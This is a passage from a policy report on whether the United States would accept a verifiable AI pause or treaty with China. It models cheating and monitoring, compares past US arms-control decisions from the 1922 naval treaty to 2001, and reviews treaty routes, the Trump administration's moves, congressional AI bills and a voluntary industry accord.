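2. If the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.
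3. Suppose both countries pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but each keeps adding chips, and its compute doubles every six months.
4. A follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. It would draw level in 12 months if it started at once, in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years.
5. The leader has less and less time to notice and restart, so it needs more and more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

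In the simplest version of the second step, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is how many times faster copying is than the follower's own research when the leader halts. With *δ* at about 13% and *u* at 3.9, catching up takes about 12 months.

Gan then assigns each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for a breakout that its rival doesn't notice in time. If the rival does notice in time, it restarts and both are back in the open race. Cheating is no better than restraint once the rival has a 32% chance of noticing in time, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

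Each country gains 1.5 more from the agreement than from a race, so it won't spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, that is enough to discover a secret programme after 18 months on average. The chance of discovering it within 6.9 months is 32%, so 6.9 months is the shortest reaction time that still allows a deal. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, after which cooperation can't be sustained.

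| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Both countries also promise equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | month 25.5 |

These inputs are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring, and took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking reaction time is more dependable, because it follows from letting compute grow during a pause. A treaty could slow that shrinkage by limiting new chips as well as training. Plan A's five-year pause would need a limit like this or much cheaper monitoring.

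Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. If the loss of secrets increased the burden of monitoring by about 75% for the United States alone, Washington would refuse a deal from the first day, even though China would gladly sign it.

The example also gives the United States a longer lead than the three months that public models suggested in December. By the simple formula, a follower three months behind would catch up in about four to six months, depending on how much it copied. At Gan's price, the shortest workable reaction time is 6.9 months, so there would be no deal. At half that price, it is about 3.4 months, so a pause could at least begin.

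An American official might also find a 32% chance of detection far too low. It is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still get away with it 68% of the time. Cutting that figure to 10% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for.

A breakout may be less damaging to the leader than this suggests. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human scientists, because its research is much faster. A Chinese breakout would be a disaster for Washington only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance in a cyber attack.

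China has at least as much reason to fear an American breakout, because the United States has more chips and would start from a better model. Gan's main example assumes that China would always have 12 months to react to a breakout. If growing compute shortens that time too, and a year's worth of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, cooperation holds only until month 12.4. So the leader probably loses more than its rivals from inspections, but it isn't clear that it loses more from cheating.

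Strong fear of AI can make enforcement harder as well. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario on which Gan based the model, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. About six months of safety research would make a race less deadly and the threat believable, but cooperation would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

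### Talking without signing

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It argues that formal limits favour whichever country is more willing to break them. A rival could openly leave after others have planned around the rules, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty. Or it could stay and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

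R Street thinks AI is especially exposed to both dangers because it has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". A model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. R Street also worries that officials from finance ministries, such as Treasury Secretary Bessent, will agree to technical limits because they want something to announce at a summit. It would prefer something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, voluntary norms, and efforts to find common ground on military AI.

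Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is good evidence against a treaty that relies on trust, but much weaker evidence against one with inspectors in the laboratories. The convention bans the weapons but, as Brugger notes in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*, "does not contain verification measures".

Governments did try to add inspections, and the United States stopped them. They had negotiated for seven years over how to inspect suspected weapons sites without disturbing legitimate industry, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. One reason he gave was that the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). According to the Arms Control Association, he also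 said that visits had "almost no chance" of finding anything useful at guilty sites abroad.

This history supports R Street's argument in a different way. American officials thought the draft would reveal too much about the United States and too little about other countries, so by their judgment it met neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. An American government could easily raise the same objections to AI inspections, and American companies would have even more valuable secrets to protect.

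Computing power is a fair substitute for naval tonnage when a rule covers the largest training runs, because these need many thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. It works poorly for rules on research, since a handful of chips may be enough to test a new method. The claim that AI has nothing like naval tonnage is therefore only partly right, and R Street's advice is much stronger against a research ban than against a ceiling on training.

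Signing nothing has risks too, since a hotline wouldn't stop either country from building a system it can't control. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a middle course for technologies that are hard to inspect, in which governments agree on rules for behaviour rather than limits on what each may own or develop. Two countries could agree not to use AI against each other's power grids, for example, without opening their laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a cyber attack whose damage engineers can repair, but not for the permanent loss of control over a superintelligence.

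## Did the United States accept limits on earlier technologies in which it led?

Before Mahley rejected germ-weapons inspections in 2001, the United States had decided several times whether to limit a technology in which it led. It accepted equality with Britain in battleships, let its share of the votes fall in a satellite network it had founded, and refused to limit a new kind of missile. It also offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb, but on terms the Soviet Union would not accept.

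### Battleships, 1921–22

In 1921 the United States was building a fleet that Britain could not afford to match. A newspaper report from that year, kept in New Zealand's digital archive Papers Past, predicted that by 1924 the United States would have 18 *capital ships* (the largest and most heavily armed warships) designed after the 1916 Battle of Jutland, and Britain would have one.

Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington that November by offering to stop. The delegates had expected a speech of welcome, but he listed the ships that each country should scrap. The proposal, printed with his speech in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, came to these totals, in tons:

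| Country | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Fleet left |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618,000 | 227,740 | 500,650 |
| Britain | 172,000 | 411,375 | 604,450 |
| Japan | 289,100 | 159,828 | 299,700 |

The United States would scrap 30 ships, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*, and these made up 45% of all the tonnage on the list. Nearly three quarters of the American tonnage was still under construction, though some of those ships were more than 80% complete and the government had already spent over $330 million on them. Britain would scrap more of its existing fleet, so the United States was mostly giving up a future lead. If each country had kept the ships in the last column and finished the new ones, the American fleet would have totaled about 1.12 million tons and the British 0.78 million.

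The final treaty set long-term ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. The governments signed it on 6 February 1922, 86 days after Hughes spoke.

In *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, the naval historian John Maurer traces the American offer to domestic politics. President Warren Harding had wanted to finish the ships, but Senator William Borah proposed talks with Britain and Japan to cut naval spending, and Congress backed him overwhelmingly. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) explain in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that a deep recession had made military cuts popular with voters. The American lead therefore depended on money that Congress might not have provided.

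Harding also stood to gain if the other countries refused, because he could then have blamed Britain and Japan while asking Congress for the ships. He told a friendly journalist that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Neither Britain nor Japan could afford such a race. The British economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy. This is good support for Anthropic's argument that a country gets better terms when it is far ahead, but the terms Washington chose gave up superiority over Britain.

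Japan wanted 70% of American naval strength and accepted 60%. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their forward bases in the western Pacific. Hughes thought this concession gave up little, because Congress would never have paid for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. Maurer concludes that the concession gave Japan naval dominance in the region.

The treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. It restricted other ships much less, so countries competed to build cruisers instead. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the naval treaties, the kind of exit that the R Street Institute warns about. That warning is partly justified, but the treaty also encouraged the US Navy to turn two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and carriers mattered more than battleships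 in the next war. Congress did not authorise a fleet up to the treaty limits until 1934, so a lack of money, rather than the treaty, constrained the Navy for most of the treaty's life.

### The atomic bomb, 1946

In June 1946 the United States had only about nine atomic bombs, but no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed handing the whole field to an international authority. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), this authority would control the world's uranium, manage every dangerous plant and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. It was supposed to know more about atomic energy than any government, so that it could recognise cheating. Several proposals for a joint AI project have the same aim.

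The order of events was the main difficulty:

1. Governments would agree on a treaty, with punishments that no great power could veto.
2. The authority would bring uranium, plants and inspections under its control in stages.
3. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, its diplomats argued that negotiations could not be fair while one country could use its monopoly to pressure the rest. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then opposed the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further.

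Historians doubt that either government would have given up the bomb. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build one. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have stopped. In a passage quoted by the historian David Holloway in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko added that Stalin knew "Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Carnegie Endowment (2005) also reports that prominent American officials increasingly wanted to keep their country's monopoly on the bomb.

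The Baruch Plan is only a partial example of acceptance. The United States formally offered to give up its lead in atomic weapons, but it could expect the Soviet Union to refuse, and the Senate never had to vote on an agreement. The United States also knew that its lead was temporary. Baruch told the commission that another country might need only "several years" to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

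Neither proposed sequence was safe for both countries. The Baruch Plan would have had the Soviet Union open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet proposal would have had the United States destroy its bombs with no way to check what Soviet scientists were doing. Governments negotiating over AI have an easier starting point. In 1946 only the United States had bombs to give up, whereas both the United States and China now have advanced models and could stop training new ones on the same day.

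### Satellites, 1964–73

In the early 1960s no other Western country could launch a communications satellite, and the United States could have built a world network alone. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build the network with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement to join. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat under interim agreements, with COMSAT as its manager.

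Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the network. According to Forethought, this gave the United States about 60% at first, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision it also needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European government. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the United States could then decide such matters without European support, but not without any of its partners.

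In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. Everyone expected Europe to have better technology and more bargaining power by then, and American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the network, took management away from COMSAT by 1979 and made it easier for other countries to set up regional systems.

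The United States accepted this because it wanted other things more than lasting control. It was losing the space race and needed a quick success. It hoped to win influence in developing countries, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that mainly served rich ones. It also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory. American officials cared most about the early decisions, especially choosing a type of satellite that could serve poor countries cheaply, and they secured that choice while the United States still held a majority of the votes.

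Intelsat fits Ikenberry's idea of strategic restraint well, since the United States gave its partners a growing say while its lead was still large. But Intelsat's rules did not limit American military power. The armed forces ran their own classified satellites, and American export rules kept much of the military technology from Intelsat. The Soviet Union did not join, and in 1971 it launched a rival network that remained small.

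### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

By 1968 the United States had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads, about three times as many as the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of that year put no limit on either arsenal. It allows the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any.

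The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, to admit the international inspectors who check other members' nuclear plants. President Lyndon Johnson still volunteered to open American civilian plants to inspection, except those important to national security, so that other countries would not feel their industries were being singled out.

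The United States made some concessions. It promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, without a deadline. It also dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO members would own jointly. The Soviet Union had opposed the plan because it might have given West Germany some control over the weapons. The Senate approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 83 votes to 15 in March 1969.

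Historians usually explain American support for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by the fear that many more countries would soon have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and China tested its first device the next year. Each new nuclear power would have reduced both American and Soviet freedom of action. India refused to join because it considered the treaty unfair.

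An AI version of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the United States and China keep frontier AI and require every other country to do without it. The United States could easily accept that. It would not change the race between the two countries, just as the treaty did not change the nuclear arms race.

### Multiple warheads, 1969–72

In August 1968 the United States began testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. MIRVs were a cheap way to double or triple the number of American warheads without building more missiles, and they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

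Missiles with multiple warheads also made a surprise attack more tempting. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys. If a missile has eight accurate warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo, one missile can destroy four. In a crisis, both sides would then have a reason to fire first.

Gerard Smith, who led the American team at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), proposed in 1969 that the United States and the Soviet Union "stop where we are" by freezing the number of missile launchers and banning both missile defences and MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reconstructs the argument from American archives. Smith's agency warned that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest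 missiles by 1978. With 400 such missiles, it could aim 3,200 warheads at the American land-based force.

The timing mattered because both countries could check a ban on flight tests from a distance, using satellites and radar. Once the tests were over, nobody outside could tell whether a missile carried one warhead or several. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive concluded that checking a ban on deployment alone would probably require random inspections of warheads, which "would almost certainly not be negotiable".

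President Richard Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. But the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a suspension of new strategic weapons, so in 1970 the White House offered a ban that it expected Moscow to refuse. The offer required inspections on Soviet soil. It would also have banned testing and deployment but not production, which suited the United States because it had already done many of its tests. The Soviet Union had not started testing, so it replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed tests. An official American advisory committee later pointed out, in another document in the National Security Archive, that the United States had never proposed a test ban without inspectors.

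The SALT I agreement of May 1972 allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 missile launchers and the United States 1,710. Because of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, the American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones 3,700. A government briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), praised the deal for "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own programs".

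The advantage did not last, because the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, about four years after the United States, and added roughly 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. By then the White House had become interested in limits. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Kissinger, 1973) included among its options for Nixon a freeze on all MIRVs, which would have left the Soviet Union with none. Another option would have kept MIRVs off Soviet land-based missiles while the United States kept its advantage. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept either when its own MIRVs were almost ready.

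Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, is sceptical in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), pointing to a July 1970 memo in which Kissinger explained to Nixon how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* also objects that the Senate had warned him. Kissinger's regret is therefore good evidence that the lead was not worth keeping, though it does little to show that nobody had seen the danger.

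The United States had serious reasons to refuse. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year while the United States added none, and Kissinger saw MIRVs as the counterweight. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan, because Washington never offered it. In 1964 the Soviet Union had rejected an American proposal for a freeze because it was behind, and Kieninger finds that its leaders wanted to negotiate only after catching up. China might respond the same way to a limit on compute that locked in the American advantage.

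### Two refusals after the Cold War

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. By the time President Bill Clinton signed it in 1996, the United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, about half of the world's total. Supporters argued that a ban would preserve the American advantage in knowledge, since countries that had conducted fewer tests would find it harder to design advanced warheads.

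The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour of the 67 needed and 51 against. Opponents said that small secret tests might escape detection and that scientists could not be sure old warheads would keep working without new tests. Party conflict also played a part, because the Republican majority called the vote quickly, knowing that President Clinton lacked the votes. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume in the years after the vote. The Senate therefore refused to make an existing halt permanent, even though doing so would probably have helped the country keep its nuclear lead.

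The draft on germ weapons that Mahley rejected in 2001 would not have deprived the United States of a weapon it wanted either. Nixon had given up the American germ-weapons programme in 1969, three years before the convention banned such weapons. The United States did not need germ weapons because it had nuclear arms, and germ weapons were cheap enough to help much weaker countries. The remaining American lead was in the drug and biotechnology industries and in research on defence against germs.

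In September 2001, American journalists revealed that U.S. agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant that could have produced germs, to learn what an enemy might do. Officials called this work defensive, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed. AI laboratories have a similar problem, because they have to get a model to attack a computer network to measure how well it can do so.

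### Which conditions went with acceptance?

The table compares the seven decisions by five conditions that might have made limits easier to accept.

| Decision | American answer | Privileged terms | Fading lead | Costly race | Low military value | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | accepted | over Japan, not Britain | no | yes | no | yes |
| Atomic monopoly, 1946 | offered, with conditions | until controls worked | yes | not yet | no | no |
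| Satellites, 1964–73 | accepted | yes, then fewer | yes | no | mostly | yes |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | accepted | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| Multiple warheads, 1969–72 | refused | no | yes | no | no | tests only |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | refused | in effect | no | no | disputed | mostly |
| Germ-weapons inspections, 2001 | refused | no | no | no | yes | no |

All three agreements that the United States accepted put it formally above its chief rival or above most other countries, and none was meant to let its main adversary catch up. Japan had to accept a smaller fleet, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the two superpowers the same privileges but left the American lead in warheads in place. Intelsat for AGI, with its American majority, resembles these agreements more than an equal ceiling or Plan A does.

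Naval parity with Britain is the exception, and the United States accepted it largely because Congress did not want to pay for the ships. Opposition in Congress had a similar influence on SALT. The Senate came within one vote of stopping Nixon's missile defence system in 1969, and *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* admits that the full system could not get through Congress. The administration then signed a treaty that limited missile defences. In both cases the government traded away weapons it might not have been able to build.

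A fading lead made the United States more willing to accept limits only when officials believed it was fading. The American negotiators of Intelsat expected Europe to catch up, so they gave up some of their future votes in exchange for early control. In contrast, Kissinger told the Senate in 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. American officials today could likewise believe either that their lead in chips and models will fade or that it will last.

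A weapon's military value is a poor predictor of whether the United States accepted limits on it, since the country limited its battleships but refused inspections for weapons it had already given up. Acceptance is more closely connected with how easy a limit is to verify. However, a government that dislikes a limit can exaggerate the difficulty of verifying it, as the White House did in 1970. An American objection that an AI agreement cannot be verified could therefore be sincere or a pretext for refusing.

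### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Seven cases are very few. Without the Baruch Plan, three are acceptances and three are refusals. If a condition were present in three of those six cases at random, it would have a one in 20 chance of matching the three acceptances exactly. With five such conditions, all independent, the chance that at least one would match is about 23%. Judging whether a condition was present also takes some interpretation, and anyone who does it already knows how each case turned out.

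In 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the United States no privileged status and lets international inspectors visit American chemical plants. Adding this treaty to the cases would weaken the link between privileged terms and American acceptance, and would show that American industry can tolerate some foreign inspection.

The historian Niall Ferguson draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). He calls for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control, and recalls that the superpowers turned to arms limits after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The comparison shows that bitter rivals can negotiate, but it gives less reason to expect a leader to limit its own lead. The main agreement on strategic weapons came ten years after the crisis, when the Soviet Union had overtaken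 the United States in missiles, and it did not limit MIRVs.

AI also advances much faster than these technologies did. The American lead in MIRVs lasted about four years, and SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. A three-month lead in AI would be about as long as the Washington naval conference, from Hughes's speech to the signing. The lead could disappear or triple while diplomats were still negotiating over it.

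When Harding cancelled a battleship, taxpayers no longer had to pay for it, but a limit on privately funded AI would cost companies income and save the Treasury very little. Ferguson counts the capacity of capital markets among the constraints on the race, because AI companies may need up to $9 trillion for construction over five years. If investors stopped lending, companies might welcome a joint limit to save money, as Congress did in 1921. Until then, Washington has much less financial reason to accept a limit on AI than it had for battleships.

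Intelsat comes closest to AI as a commercial technology, but Forethought puts today's market for satellite communications at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. It argues that larger benefits make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal to an ally. That is a good reason for allies to join, but it also means that the votes Washington would have to give up now are worth far more than those it gave up in 1973.

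The danger was also different, because in all seven cases Americans mainly feared what other countries might do with the technology. A battleship could not act against its own navy, and a warhead could not improve its own design. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a president would respond if convinced that an American AI system threatened the United States.

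## Who inside the United States would have to agree, and what could change their minds?

A president who came to fear American AI could promise China restraint without anyone else's approval. Binding American companies or the next president to that promise would require the consent of many other people. Dominance in AI matters a great deal to the companies that sell AI and to the military officers who may have to fight with it, but polls suggest that most voters care more about keeping AI under control.

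### Four ways to make a promise

| Route | American consent needed | Example | When the US took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | president and two thirds of the senators present | INF Treaty on missiles | 1988–2019 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | president and a majority in both houses | SALT I limits on missile launchers | 1972–77, then informally until 1986 |
| Executive agreement | president | Paris climate agreement | 2016–20 and 2021–26 |
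| Political pledge | president | Iran nuclear deal | 2015–18 |

A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to get. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it, so it nearly always needs support from both parties. The Senate can also attach conditions. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required that samples inspectors collected in the United States not go to foreign laboratories. Congress took another 18 months to pass the law implementing the convention, and that law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Senators could write similar exceptions for AI laboratories, and China would then want the same ones.

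A treaty on frontier AI would also need a law of this kind to set rules for private companies, pay for inspections and punish violations. The House of Representatives would therefore have a say even though it doesn't vote on treaties.

Approval by both houses needs only simple majorities, although Senate rules usually raise the requirement there to 60 votes. Congress approved the SALT I limits on missile launchers this way in 1972. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the Soviet Union could keep more launchers, and Congress added his amendment, which asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Jackson demanded equality, not superiority, so an equal ceiling on AI training would meet his demand.

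A president can avoid Congress by signing an executive agreement under powers he already has. But under a 1961 law, only a treaty or an act of Congress can oblige the United States to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Lawyers could argue for years over whether a data centre is an armament, though an agreement to set up a hotline would not raise that question.

The promise Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions is a political pledge, which creates no legal obligation, so either leader could drop it at any time.

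### Would an American signature last?

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Trump withdrew from it in 2019 by giving six months' notice, without asking the Senate. He had a serious reason, since the United States had concluded that Russia was deploying a banned missile. He also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. The American military tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after the treaty ended.

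The Iran deal is more worrying for a country that intends to keep its word. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was complying. Trump still left the deal in May 2018 and put the sanctions back. Forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a 2015 letter that the next president could cancel the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

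The United States has joined the Paris agreement twice and left it twice. Other governments had weakened a passage on cutting emissions, changing "shall" to "should", to help President Obama avoid a Senate vote. US membership still didn't survive a change of president.

China would have to consider this record before closing a laboratory or publishing its methods. Suppose Beijing expects a 30% chance of US withdrawal at the start of each presidential term. A deal signed in 2027 would then have about a one-in-three chance of surviving the inaugurations of 2029, 2033 and 2037. A long notice period would help only if inspections continued until its last day.

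Congress can make it harder for a president to withdraw from an AI agreement. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law. It could also write the agreement's limits into American law, where they would remain in force even if a president withdrew. But presidents decide how to enforce the law. In 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

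A treaty is more durable than a pledge, but the difference is smaller than the two-thirds Senate vote it requires might suggest. The strongest protection may be the practical consequences of leaving, because a president is less likely to leave an agreement if companies have adapted to it and the United States would lose its inspectors in China.

### The president and his advisers

Trump gave his plainest reason for avoiding a larger deal on 29 September 2026, days after he and Xi had agreed to set up an incident channel. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." This is the most direct evidence that the lead makes him reluctant, though it did not stop him from accepting the channel, a small step that conceded little.

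Trump's advisers have fought over how much control the government should take over AI at home. An early draft of the June executive order would have required 90 days of testing before a company could release a frontier model. The White House scrapped that draft in May. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes weeks of internal conflict before Trump signed the voluntary 30-day version.

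Those who wanted more control then got much of it by other means. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for some weeks. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls this a secret, de facto licensing system and says it may be an opening for diplomacy because it shows Washington is willing to act.

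That opening is narrower than it looks, because Beijing can't rely on American restraint that it can't see and that a court or a new president could end. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the rules by which it would vet models. The Center for American Progress argues that Trump took the power to vet them "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". The June restrictions also came from officials' worry that China and Russia would exploit the models, and had little to do with shared danger.

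Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the adviser most involved in talks with China, does not support a halt. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, his objection would be met if China offered to pause under inspection. But the Center for American Progress recognises that Chinese cooperation might not change the American position at all.

### What the armed forces would ask for

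Military leaders have no vote on an agreement, but senators listen to them. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, supported a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water only if the government kept up an active programme of underground tests, funded its weapons laboratories well, stayed ready to resume the banned tests, and improved its ability to detect Soviet tests. President Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

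To win military officers' support for an AI agreement, the United States might likewise have to continue research in secret government laboratories, keep spare chips for a quick restart and spy more on Chinese companies. Each step would reassure the officers but would look to China like preparation to break out of the agreement.

The Pentagon has its own reasons to want some limits. A commander can't use a system that may ignore orders, and American forces depend on computer networks that rogue AI agents could attack. Those reasons support shared tests and rules on particular uses, which would leave the armed forces free to buy better models. A cap on frontier training would hold back the commercial models the Pentagon buys, so officers would probably accept it only if they were confident that China was obeying it too.

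### Congress wants safeguards and hates selling chips to China

Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the fast-moving technology and "elusive" consensus.

The bills have become much stronger since the summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July, with audits and incident reports for the largest developers. Obernolte presented it as ensuring that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer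 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals from December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.
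- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others.

The SAFE AI Act matters most for an international agreement. It would let CAISI, the government's testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs they use in development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A president could then offer China a limit already enforceable under American law. Because the United States would have slowed its own companies anyway, it would benefit from China slowing down too without giving up anything more.

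Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits would become available in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. Trump also opposes federal AI legislation. If he vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto, which is at least as hard as approving a treaty.

An agreement that gave China more chips would meet far more resistance in Congress than one that set equal safety rules. In early December members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. The looser chip controls that Xi wants might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but they are among the hardest concessions to get through Congress.

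### A voluntary accord with deadlines

The companies' main commitment so far is to the White House. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The accord's four parts include internal controls on what models can do, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to review the results. The accord suggests that the government might one day turn these steps into law.

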